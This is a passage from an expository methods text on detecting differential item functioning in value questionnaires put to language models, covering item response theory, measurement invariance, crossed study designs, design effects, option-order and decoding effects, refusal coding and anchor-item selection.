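# Differential item functioning in value questions put to language models: finding and removing biased items across languages, framings and model families

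## What differential item functioning means for value questions put to language models

A single question in a test or questionnaire shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents from two groups have different chances of giving a particular answer, even though they are at the same level on whatever is being measured. Psychometricians, who specialise in measuring ability and attitude, developed the idea in educational testing to find exam questions that were harder for one group of pupils than for equally able pupils from another. In *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026) say that methods for detecting DIF go back about fifty years, and they define it for attitudes as well as abilities.

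Researchers now give questionnaires about values to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often to compare what different developers' models favour on matters such as authority, fairness or loyalty. Each item in a questionnaire is one value question with its answer options, in one wording. If some items work differently for different models, the comparison goes wrong. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is a way to find those items.

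### One item, several explanations

Suppose language models are asked to agree or disagree with the statement "Children should learn to respect authority", and one developer's models agree in 50% of their replies while another's agree in 77%. The natural reading is that the second developer's models value authority more.

But suppose also that the second group answered in Chinese and the first in English. The translator may have chosen a word for "authority" that suggests expertise more than command, which would make the Chinese sentence easier to agree with. The framing may have differed too. Framing is everything in the prompt around the item's content, such as whether the model must answer as itself or as a typical citizen of some country, and whether it can write freely or must pick an option. Or one developer may have trained its models to decline such questions. If half of the replies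 are refusals, the 77% describes only the other half.

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Scores on authority, loyalty and purity were higher in Chinese, and scores on fairness were lower. Even after five attempts, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no usable answer to 37.81% of the items, compared with 1.94% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The share of such items averaged 26.37% for the three models from Chinese developers and 6.80% for the other six. Scores also changed with a second version of the instructions, most on the moral questionnaire, but the two versions were run more than two months apart and the models may have changed in between.

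Shao and colleagues also found that the effects of language were concentrated in a subset of the items. A few badly functioning items would produce this pattern, but a real difference in values that only some items measure would produce a similar one. Their item comparisons do not first match the models on the value in question, so they are not a DIF test and cannot distinguish between these explanations.

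Other work suggests that nuisance effects, such as refusals and translation differences, are large enough to matter. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues that found refusal rates near 30% on standard human scales and score deviations of 5–20% between translated versions of the same item.

### Item response theory

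To separate these explanations an analyst needs some account of how an answer depends on the value and how it depends on the item. Item response theory (IRT) supplies one. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a language model endorses an item is

P(endorse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the value trait, the model's position on the dimension that a set of items should measure. The analyst cannot observe θ directly and infers it from the whole pattern of a model's answers, usually on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models. The location parameter b, called difficulty in ability tests, is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of endorsing the item. The discrimination parameter a sets how steeply the probability of endorsement rises with the trait.

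Suppose the authority item has a = 1.5 and b = 0. A model at θ = 0 endorses it half of the time, a model at θ = 1 does so 82% of the time, and a model at θ = −1 only 18%. A much stronger statement, such as that children should obey every order without question, might have the same a but b = 2, and the average model would endorse it in about 5% of its replies. If the authority item's a were 0.5, the figures at θ = 1 and θ = −1 would be 62% and 38%, and we would learn far less about a model's position from its answer.

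Using the word "trait" does not imply that a language model has convictions. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such terms for systematic patterns in a model's answers and leave open what causes them. That is enough for the mathematics, which requires only that one dimension account for most of the pattern.

Most value questionnaires offer a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, which the graded response model can handle. It keeps θ and a but gives each item a location for each boundary between neighbouring options, so a five-point scale has four. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) applied the closely related generalized partial credit model to 105 statements about economic and social politics in the United States, with a separate first stage for whether a language model answered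 at all. Because each item has several locations, DIF can occur at one boundary and not the others. For example, translating "strongly agree" with a milder phrase may shift only the top boundary.

### Measurement invariance

The demand that a questionnaire work in the same way for every group has a formal statement, which goes back to Meredith (1993). Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against giving human tests to AI systems, restate it. Write X for the answers, θ for the trait and g for the group. The questionnaire is measurement invariant if

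F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ) for all answers, trait levels and groups

where F is the cumulative distribution function, which fixes the probability of every possible answer. In words: among models at the same trait level, knowing which group a model belongs to does not improve a prediction of its answers. The equation allows the groups to differ in θ by any amount. DIF is a breach of it at a particular item.

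There are weaker forms of invariance. Factor analysis, which is related to IRT but older, treats each answer as a linear function of the trait, X = α + λθ + ε, with an intercept α, a loading λ and noise ε. Metric invariance requires only that the loadings be equal across groups. A one-unit rise in the trait then changes the expected answer by the same amount in every group, but one group can still give higher answers at every level of the trait because its intercepts are higher. Comparing the average scores of two groups of models therefore requires equal intercepts as well.

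Researchers who study human values disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, builds on the emancipative values index of the political scientist Christian Welzel, who rejects the strict requirement. Sokolov's analysis of the same index found that, among human respondents, it is not invariant across countries, except for its pro-choice component. Questions borrowed from human surveys may therefore already function differently across countries before any language model answers them. Sühr and colleagues point out that when invariance fails, either the instrument is at fault or the construct differs between the groups, and the equation alone does not show which.

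For a single item, Cichrová and colleagues write the breach straight into the two-parameter model. With G = 0 for a reference group and G = 1 for the group under comparison, the log-odds of endorsement become

(a + a_DIF · G)(θ − b − b_DIF · G)

and the item is free of DIF when both added terms are zero. A shift in b alone gives uniform DIF, a group difference that is constant across trait levels. A difference in a gives non-uniform DIF, which changes with the trait. The table shows both for the authority item.

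| Trait level θ | Reference group (a = 1.5, b = 0) | Uniform DIF (b = −0.8) | Non-uniform DIF (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 18% | 43% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| +1 | 82% | 94% | 62% |

The uniform gap is constant in log-odds, at 1.2 for every trait level, but in percentage points it narrows towards the ends of the scale, where both curves flatten. The non-uniform case is easier to miss. The second group endorses the item more often than the reference group below zero and less often above it. If both groups are spread evenly around zero, these differences cancel, so both groups endorse the item 50% of the time overall and comparing totals reveals no difference.

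### Impact and DIF

A difference between groups in the trait itself is called impact. Most people who compare the values of language models hope to measure impact, but on a single item it is indistinguishable from uniform DIF.

The authority item shows why. At a = 1.5, b = 0 and θ = 0, endorsement is 50%. If the second group really does favour authority more, so that its θ is 0.8 higher, endorsement rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. If θ stays the same but the translated sentence is easier to agree with, so that b is 0.8 lower, endorsement is also 77%, because the formula depends only on the difference between θ and b. Even a million more replies to the same item would only make the estimate of 77% more precise, without showing whether θ or b had changed.

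The other items help distinguish impact from DIF. Suppose the questionnaire has ten authority items, all with a = 1.5 and b = 0. If the second group endorses all ten at 77%, the likely explanation is impact. If it endorses nine at 50% and one at 77%, that one item has DIF. A DIF test estimates each model's θ from the questionnaire, uses the estimate as a matching score, and checks whether models with the same score but from different groups still answer the item differently.

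The procedure misses bias that shifts every item in the same way. If the translator softened all ten statements, all ten move to 77% and the result looks like a real difference in values. A habit of agreeing with anything has the same effect when every item counts agreement in the same direction. DIF analysis finds items that depart from the rest, so it needs anchor items, which the analyst can assume work the same way in all groups.

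Direct tests of this kind on language models are recent. Ye and colleagues described the use of IRT to detect DIF across model families as "still nascent". (A model family is a set of models that share a developer, base model or training recipe.) Several studies have appeared since, mostly on questions with right answers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to values. It analysed 81 models on 398 items from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, but once models were matched on overall refusal, no item crossed the threshold for DIF. This suggests that the gap is impact rather than DIF, though a test on so few models can miss moderate DIF.

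Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Matching the models on one overall score flagged 13 items. When they matched on separate scores for plain requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one item was still flagged. Perhaps the overall score had mixed several behaviours, so that models with equal totals were not alike. But the researchers concede that the narrower scores come from the same items being tested and can hide real differences between developers.

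There is still little evidence of this sort for value questions. Wachter and colleagues list detecting DIF between model families as one advantage of applying IRT to political statements, but most value studies, including the one by Shao and colleagues, compare answers or scores without formally testing for DIF.

An item can show DIF without being biased. Cichrová and colleagues treat DIF as a sign that an attribute other than the main trait affects the answer, and advise keeping the item if the test should measure that attribute too. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of 42,180 items from American school assessments, found that many of the words associated with DIF reflected minor topics that the test's designers had included on purpose. The authority item is also about children. Two groups of models might agree on the authority of courts and governments but differ on upbringing,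 and whether that is a fault in the item depends on whether the questionnaire is meant to cover the family. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) estimated a separate effect for every item and model family on five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They likewise caution that a large effect shows that the families differ after adjustment but does not establish that the item is unfair.

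### How bias can pass for discrimination

So far a faulty item has distorted a comparison between groups. It can also look like the best item in the pool.

Suppose models in family A have θ near −1 and models in family B have θ near +1. Models in A endorse a certain item 20% of the time and models in B 80%, for a reason unrelated to the value being measured, perhaps because the wording resembles a stock phrase that B's developer used in training. Within each family the item has no slope, so a model in B with a somewhat higher θ is no more likely to endorse it than one with a somewhat lower θ.

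An analyst who pools the families will fit a single curve. Its log-odds rise from −1.39 (20%) to +1.39 (80%) over two units of θ, so its slope is about 1.39. Scatter within the families lowers the slope only a little, to about 1.2 if the models spread around their family's position with a standard deviation of 0.5. The true slope is zero, yet the estimate is close to the genuine authority item's slope of 1.5.

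Adding family to the regression corrects this, because the slope then falls to zero and the family term accounts for the whole 2.77. This works only if models within a family differ in θ. If every model in A were at exactly −1 and every model in B at exactly +1, family and trait would be the same variable, and no regression could separate their effects. Another problem is that θ is estimated from the answers to the pool. If the pool has enough family-driven items, θ becomes a measure of family membership, and the sound items seem only weakly related to it.

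Testing for DIF has to come before shortening a questionnaire. Researchers who cut a long questionnaire down to a short form tend to keep the most discriminating items, since an item's statistical information at its own location grows with the square of its discrimination, a. By that standard, the false item, with a = 1.39, counts for almost twice as much as an unbiased item with a = 1. If a pool of 60 items contained ten of the false kind and the rest had discriminations around 1, a fifteen-item short form built from the steepest slopes could include all ten. False items would then make up two thirds of the short form, compared with one sixth of the pool. The short form would separate the two families more sharply than the full questionnaire did, and researchers could easily mistake this for a gain in precision.

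Some evidence suggests that discrimination estimates are unstable across languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted IRT models to the answers of about 100 language models on translated benchmarks of school mathematics and general knowledge. For the mathematics items, agreement between languages on how the items ranked, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.526 for location and 0.185 for discrimination. An item that separated models sharply in one language often did not in another, and a check on split halves of the model pool suggested that noise within each language was not the main cause.

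Unstable discrimination estimates made item selection worse on the general knowledge benchmark. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items by location alone, the resulting ranking of models left out of the fitting correlated at 0.932 with the ranking of those models on the full set. When they also used discrimination to choose items, the correlation fell to 0.831. On the mathematics benchmark it fell only from 0.970 to 0.953. These benchmarks use questions with right answers, and unstable discrimination does not prove the family effect in the example above. But item locations were also less stable across languages in the non-science subjects than in science and medicine, and value questions probably have more in common with the non-science subjects.

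## Collecting the answers: models, languages, framings and repeated runs

A researcher has to vary language, framing and model family separately to tell their effects apart. If one developer's models answer only in Chinese and another's only in English, no later analysis can show whether a difference comes from the developer or the language. A crossed design avoids this by putting every item to every model in every combination of language and framing.

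Language and framing then vary within each model, so each answer in Chinese can be paired with the same model's answer in English. Pairing removes much of the noise caused by differences between models. Suppose 40 models endorse the authority item at rates with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models, and switching to Chinese raises a model's rate by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the rise is 8/√40, or 1.3 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. If 40 models had answered in English and a different 40 in Chinese, the standard error would be 20 × √(2/40), or 4.5 points, and a rise of 5 points could easily be chance.

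In *GYROval*, eleven of the twenty models answered the same items in English and in Russian. The researchers also split the runs from a single condition at random into two parts and compared them to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Answers from the same model cannot be paired across families, because each model belongs to only one. A comparison between families therefore compares different models, and models from the same family may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the value trait.

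Consider what a full design costs. A study takes 40 models, five from each of eight families, and puts 60 items to them in four languages and three framings, with two orders of the answer options and five runs of every prompt:

40 × 4 × 3 × 60 × 2 × 5 = 288,000 calls

Five runs take 7,200 calls per model, or 288,000 for 40 models. Using one run instead would cut the total to 57,600. Doubling the number of models to 80, with one run each, would take 115,200 calls, so a researcher who can find more models should usually prefer them to more runs.

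The count assumes one item per call, each in a fresh conversation. Putting the whole questionnaire into one conversation is cheaper, but earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. This breaks item response theory's assumption that a model's answers to different items are related only through the trait being measured.

### Repeated runs and the design effect

Five runs of 40 models give 200 replies to an item, but not 200 respondents. Replies from the same source tend to agree, and statisticians call such a group of replies a cluster. If each cluster has n replies and two replies from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is

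1 + ρ(n − 1)

The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. If each model's five replies to an item form a cluster and ρ is 0.9, the design effect is 4.6, so the five replies count as only 5/4.6, or about 1.09, independent replies. Treating all 200 replies as separate respondents would make the standard errors too small by a factor of √4.6, or about 2.1. A group difference of one correct standard error, which is well within chance, would then look significant at the 5% level.

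Correlations this high are realistic. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven open-weight models on whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times. On a set of 150 items with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ρ between repeated judgments lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More runs would not have helped much, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is two when ρ is 0.50. These judgments had correct answers, but repeated answers to value items can be even more alike. In *GYROval*, thousands of replies per model had an effective sample size of only 214–296.

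Even a low correlation within clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size if the clusters are large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, reused 350 prompts across eight model variants and three sets of safety instructions. The correlation between replies to the same prompt was only 0.171, but with about 25 replies per prompt the design effect was 5.15, so the 8,830 replies were equivalent to roughly 1,716 independent ones.

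Repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's own answers but add no information about how an item works across models, which the item's location and discrimination describe. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated item response data for between 25 and 1,000 models. The uncertainty in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

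Forty models is a small number by this standard. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. It found that the estimation methods that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable item parameters when there are few models or their abilities are far from normally distributed. Abilities are likely to be far from normally distributed in a set drawn from a few families, because they tend to cluster by family.

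### Near-duplicates and fine-tunes

A study can get more respondents by collecting more models. Thousands of open models are available for download, but many are fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained a little further. A hundred fine-tunes of one base model may give only as much information as a handful of independent models.

The design effect applies here too, with the family as the cluster. If answers to an item correlate at 0.5 between models from the same family, five models per family give a design effect of 3, and 40 models count as about 13 independent models. At a correlation of 0.2, they count as about 22.

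Two models with different names sometimes amount to a single respondent. In *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, both from the Russian company Yandex, gave identical proportions of answers on all 214 scenarios for which they had usable replies, so the panel of twenty models effectively contained nineteen. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) excluded fine-tuned, merged and distilled models before fitting its item response models, because clusters of similar models can skew the estimates. That rule would be too strict for value questions. Chatbots get much of their manner of answering from training after the base model is complete, so the rule would exclude most of the systems that people use. Keeping one or two fine-tunes per base model is a reasonable compromise.

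Model family is an imperfect guide to similarity. Shao and colleagues found that two Claude models had nearly overlapping profiles on most dimensions, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite differed clearly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same items had an average correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme items, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. This is evidence against assuming that family is always the main source of dependence between models, although errors in numerical estimates may behave differently from answers about authority or loyalty, which developers deliberately shape.

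It is better to measure the similarity between language models, but raw agreement is a poor measure because two unrelated models will agree on most items if nearly every model endorses them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) therefore often uses item response models, which allow for differences between items, as the baseline for judging how correlated two language models are. For a value questionnaire, the analyst would first fit an item response model to the answers, then look for pairs of language models whose remaining deviations match. If a pair matches almost perfectly, the analyst should keep only one of the two.

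### Personas as extra respondents

An easier way to enlarge the sample is to have each language model answer under many personas. Using 25 personas for each of 40 models would give 1,000 apparent respondents, nominally enough to fit any item response model.

The personas are a problem because they share the same underlying model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 31 models the profiles of 30 real survey respondents and drew 20 answers per profile. On the statement "I don't like changes", rated from 1 to 5, the people's own answers ranged from 1 to 4. One model gave the answer 2 in 552 of 560 draws. Another model's answers varied, but they correlated at −0.94 with a single profile field, the stated relevance of the changes to the person, and at −0.10 with the people's own answers. The best model on this item reached a correlation of 0.26 with the people's answers and never answered 1,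 which eight of the 30 people had chosen.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) offers the explanation that a model judges what someone with a given profile would be expected to say and applies a few cues from the profile much more consistently than real people do. If so, the damage to a DIF study goes beyond an inflated sample size. Answers to items that touch on those cues would rise and fall together across personas, and an item response model would therefore give these items high discrimination estimates.

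Personas can also create something that looks like DIF. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open-weight models on American data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Across more than 70,000 answers, adding a persona did not clearly improve the overall match with real respondents. Most items hardly changed, but a small subset was badly distorted. A DIF test would flag such a subset, though the persona prompt would be the cause. Personas are therefore better treated as a framing to compare within each model than as a substitute for more models.

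### The limit set by few families

Comparisons between groups of families, such as those from Chinese and American developers, are more tightly limited by the number of families. Suppose each group contains four of the eight families. A permutation test measures how often randomly relabelling the families would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The analyst has to relabel whole families because models from the same family are not independent.

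Eight families can be divided into two groups of four, one for each condition, in only 70 ways. Swapping the two groups gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/70, about 0.029. Adding more models per family, runs or items cannot lower this minimum.

For a single item, a p-value of 0.029, the smallest possible here, would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. With 60 items, some would pass by chance, so the analyst needs a correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/60. A p-value of 0.029 meets this condition only when k is at least 35, so at least 35 of the 60 items would have to reach it before any could be flagged. Fewer than half of the items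 would then be left to serve as anchors.

| Families (split evenly) | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value | Items of 60 that must reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 0.100 | impossible |
| 8 | 70 | 0.029 | 35 |
| 10 | 252 | 0.0079 | 10 |
| 12 | 924 | 0.0022 | 3 |
| 14 | 3,432 | 0.0006 | 1 |

A study therefore needs about fourteen families, seven on each side, to flag a single item with this test. Paired comparisons are easier. To test an effect of language, the analyst can randomly reverse the sign of the Chinese–English difference in each family. Eight families give 2⁸ = 256 patterns and a smallest p-value of 0.0078, so ten items would be enough. If the 40 models can be treated as independent, the limit practically disappears.

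Regression models can produce smaller p-values from eight families, but only by relying on assumptions that can't be checked with so few families. *GYROval* cites a standard recommendation of about 50 clusters for the usual corrected standard errors and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8–12% of the time.

A researcher can also compare two specific developers, using their models as the units. Stewart and colleagues did this for OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers in their data with enough models for a stable comparison of items. The conclusion then applies only to those two developers.

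Zheng and Yang tested the item pool as a whole. They split the models' owners into two halves, estimated the family effects on knowledge questions separately in each half, and compared the agreement between the halves with the agreement found in 500 random reshufflings among comparable items. This test can show that family effects recur without requiring a tiny p-value on every item.

### Option order

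Language models often favour an option because of its position or its label. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2024), cited in *GYROval*, LLaMA-30B chose option A on 34.6% of 1,000 items and option D on only 15.8%, although the answers were evenly distributed. GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred C, at 32.3%. Because the preference differs between models, a fixed order can make a model seem to favour whichever value is listed in the position it prefers.

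Counterbalancing means asking each item with its answer options in both orders. Suppose a model would agree with a statement 60% of the time based on its content, but in a fifth of its replies it picks the first option regardless of content. It then agrees 68% of the time when "agree" comes first and 48% when "agree" comes second. The average is 58%, which is close to 60% but pulled slightly towards 50%. A five-option scale can be counterbalanced by presenting it once from disagreement to agreement and once in reverse.

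The analyst should keep the order of the options in the data as a variable, to count how often a model's choice flips when the options swap places. A model family with a high flip rate on one item may be reacting to the item's format rather than its content.

*GYROval* illustrates the risk of presenting options in a fixed order. Its main run did not counterbalance the order because a pilot of unrecorded sample size had found no substantial order effects. Each item asks for a choice between two poles of a value, and the score counts choices of one pole. That pole was the second option in 129 of the 141 items where an automatic check could identify it. A model with a general preference for second options would therefore score higher, and *GYROval*'s 30 or more runs per item would not correct the error. Wang and colleagues, whose results *GYROval* cites, compared extra repeats with swapped orders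 at equal cost. Swapping gave slightly higher agreement for GPT-4, at 62.5% against 60.9%.

### Sampling settings and prompting

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, called a token, and the sampling settings determine how it picks one. The most important setting is temperature. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40%, it will agree in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1, in 64% at 0.7 and in all of them at 0, where it always takes the most probable token. With this last method, called greedy decoding, two models that barely differ, one giving "agree" a probability of 51% and the other 49%, will give opposite answers every time.

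The effect on survey questions can be large. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in English, German and Czech. He compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7, and prompts that ask only for a number with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask for a justification first. He converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and measured the squared difference between each model's average answers and those of people in several countries.

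This difference between human populations ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Mistral with chain-of-thought prompts differed from the American averages by 0.022 when sampled and by 0.188 under greedy decoding. Changing the decoding method thus moved the same model from close to Western countries to further from the American averages than any two of the countries were from each other. Greedy decoding gave the larger difference in all eight combinations of model and prompt that he reports for the United States.

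Libovický recommends chain-of-thought prompts with sampling, but the evidence is weaker for chain-of-thought than for sampling. When answers were sampled, chain-of-thought brought Mistral closer to the American averages, from 0.041 to 0.022, but moved EuroLLM further away, from 0.059 to 0.125. The four models have only seven to nine billion parameters and are well behind current systems, where the effects may differ in size. He also measures similarity to people over the whole questionnaire, which cannot show whether a change of settings affects all items or only some. A DIF study can test this by treating the form of the prompt as one of its framings.

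Libovický found that about 100 samples were necessary for a stable estimate, where most earlier studies had used between one and ten. That many samples give a precise picture of one model's answers, which matters when comparing the model with a country, so he treats each conversation as comparable to one survey respondent. For estimating how an item works across models, however, those conversations are repeated runs of a single respondent, so the advice against spending the budget on runs still applies.

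Researchers should use the same temperature and other settings for every model family where possible, and record them along with the exact model version and date. A temperature of 0 does not guarantee reproducible answers. *GYROval* cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies.

### Answer probabilities

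Some models reveal the probabilities behind their answers, and these hold more information than a single reply. Fractional-response item response models can use them. Let q be the probability that a model assigns to endorsing an item, and let P be the probability that the two-parameter formula predicts from θ, a and b. The item's contribution to the fit is

q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

An ordinary reply is the special case where q is 0 or 1. The method requires only that q equal P on average among models at the same trait level, so the analyst can combine models that provide probabilities with models that do not.

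In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, adding 50 models with answer probabilities to 100 models with ordinary replies improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more with ordinary replies. The simulations assumed that the two formats agree on average, but they did not agree in real data. For 22 models with both kinds of record on a knowledge benchmark, ordinary replies tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. Much of the gap closed when the researchers replaced each probability with the model's most probable option, which is what greedy decoding would have produced.

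This can mislead a DIF study because answer format tends to vary with model family. Probabilities are usually available for open-weight models but not for many commercial ones, and models that reason before answering have no simple probability for the final option. If one family has values such as 0.6 and another has only 0 and 1 because it was run at temperature 0, the difference in format could be mistaken for a difference in values. Repeated runs help because, for one-token answers sampled at temperature 1 with no other restriction on the sampling, the share of runs in which a model endorses the item estimates the same probability, q.

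### Coding the replies

Each reply needs one of at least four codes: a position on the scale, a neutral answer, a refusal or an unreadable reply. A neutral answer is a choice of the middle option and belongs on the scale, unlike a refusal. If a model answers 5 out of 5 on half of the items and declines the other half, coding the refusals as 3 would lower its average to 4 and make a model with strong stated views look moderate.

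Unreadable replies, which include blanks, cut-off text and answers that match no option, can easily outnumber refusals. Of 148,500 English replies in *GYROval*, 2,658 named neither option, and only 51 of these were explicit refusals. Labelling all 2,658 as refusals would have been wrong in 98% of cases, and a researcher might then have blamed a developer's safety training for a formatting problem.

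Shao and colleagues used one code for every item that still had no valid answer after their retries. The rate of these items differed sharply by language even within a model. For Kimi-K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, it was 34.06% in English and 6.45% in Chinese. Because all these items share one code, readers can't tell whether Kimi-K2 declined more often in English, treated more items as inapplicable to an AI system, or failed to follow the answer format. Keeping the full text of every reply, and the number of attempts it took, lets others recode the data before they decide how to treat refusals in the analysis.

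## Choosing what to match models on: anchor items and response bias

Matching models on the value trait requires one scale for all groups, and the answers alone cannot supply it. In the group under comparison, the log-odds (or logit) of endorsing an item are

logit P(endorse) = a(θ + Δ − b − δ)

Here θ is a model's position within its own group, Δ is the impact relative to the reference group, and δ is the change in the item's location for this group. Suppose the analyst adds 0.5 to Δ and to every item's δ. The two additions cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same and the analyst cannot tell the two versions apart, however much data there is. *Differential Item Functioning*, a review by Wallin and Huang (2026), derives this ambiguity and compares DIF methods by the assumptions they use to resolve it.

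Discrimination is similarly ambiguous. If the models' positions are spread 20% less widely in Chinese than in English, and the analyst standardises the trait separately in each language, every item will look 20% less steep in Chinese. A test for non-uniform DIF therefore needs anchors for the spread of the trait as well as its level.

### Comparing pairs of items

The answers do show how items move relative to each other. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, define DIF by this relative movement. They argue that observations identify only the relative difficulties of items, not the difficulty of a single item, so a test should compare the distance between two items across groups.

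Suppose a set of models answers five statements about authority in English and in Chinese, and each statement has a discrimination of 1. The log-odds of endorsement are higher in Chinese by 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 1.8. A model that endorses each statement half of the time in English would endorse them 57%, 55%, 60%, 57% and 86% of the time in Chinese.

Each item's rise is the impact minus the item's own shift in location, Δ − δ, so subtracting one item's rise from another's removes Δ. Item five moved 1.4 to 1.6 further than each of the other four, whose movements differed by no more than 0.2. These differences are the same whatever the models' values are in Chinese.

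They still do not show which items are biased. If the questionnaire had only items one and five, the analyst would know that they had moved apart by 1.5 but not which one the translator had changed. A difference of zero would not show that both items are unbiased either, because the translator may have softened them equally.

The analyst has to decide how much of the rise is impact before saying anything about item five alone. The table shows three choices, one per column. The last row gives the assumed impact, and the other rows give what remains for each item.

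| | Rise in log-odds | Anchor on the median | Anchor on the mean | Anchor on item five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Item 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Item 3 | 0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Item 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Item 5 | 1.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Impact | | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

With the median, item five stands out and the models favour authority slightly more in Chinese. With the mean, all five items look shifted. If the analyst anchors on item five, the other four items look faulty and the apparent change in values is six times as large as with the median. All three versions fit the answers equally well.

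Most analysts would prefer the median here, because the pattern then requires only one faulty item rather than four or five. This preference depends on an assumption about how translators and models go wrong, which we can't test from the answers. When only one item is faulty, the choice matters less in a longer questionnaire. With 60 items, an item that is off by 1.5 moves the mean by 0.025.

The analyst should also divide each item's change in log-odds by that item's discrimination before comparing items. A real rise of 0.3 in the trait adds 0.6 to the log-odds of an item with a = 2 but only 0.15 for an item with a = 0.5. Without this step, the analyst would mistake the difference for DIF.

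### When most items are biased in one direction

The median fails when more than half of the items share a bias. Suppose the true impact is 0.3 and the translator softened three of the five statements, so that the rises are 0.3, 0.3, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.8. The median is 1.8, so the two unbiased items appear 1.5 too hard to endorse in Chinese, and the analyst reports a change in values of 1.8 when the true change is 0.3.

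The direction of the bias matters more than the number of faulty items. If five items show rises of 0.3, 1.6, 1.8, −0.9 and −1.2, and only the first is sound, the median is still 0.3 because two faulty items lie above it and two below.

A one-sided bias distorts the estimated impact somewhat even when it affects only a minority of items. Suppose 20 of 60 items are too easy by 1.5, and the estimated shifts of the 40 sound items scatter around the true impact with a standard deviation of 0.3. The median of all 60 shifts is then about 0.2 above the true impact, and the mean is 0.5 above it. An analyst who used the median would still find most of the faulty items but would overstate the difference in values.

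A milder Chinese phrase for "agree", or a general habit of agreeing, could easily bias most items in one direction.

### Ways of choosing anchors

Analysts rarely know in advance which items are sound, so they have devised many rules for choosing anchors. The table gives each rule's main assumption and the usual way it fails.

| Method | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| All other items | The other items are free of DIF, or their shifts cancel | A few strong shifts make sound items look faulty |
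| Iterative purification | Items flagged in the early rounds are the faulty ones | It discards the sound items and settles on the faulty ones |
| Most stable items | A preliminary ranking puts sound items first | The ranking was made on a distorted scale, or too few anchors give a noisy link |
| Regularisation | Few items have DIF | When DIF is widespread, the penalty picks the wrong scale |
| Alignment | Most differences are negligible and a few are large | Many differences are of medium size |
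| No known anchors | The largest group of items that move together is sound | Most items share a bias |

The simplest rule is to test each item with all the others as anchors. *Item purification* aside, this rule also makes the strongest assumption, which *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* (2015) says typically does not hold. In the translation example, the rule compares each item's rise with roughly the average rise of the other four. It correctly gives item five +1.5, but it gives the unbiased items values between −0.25 and −0.5.

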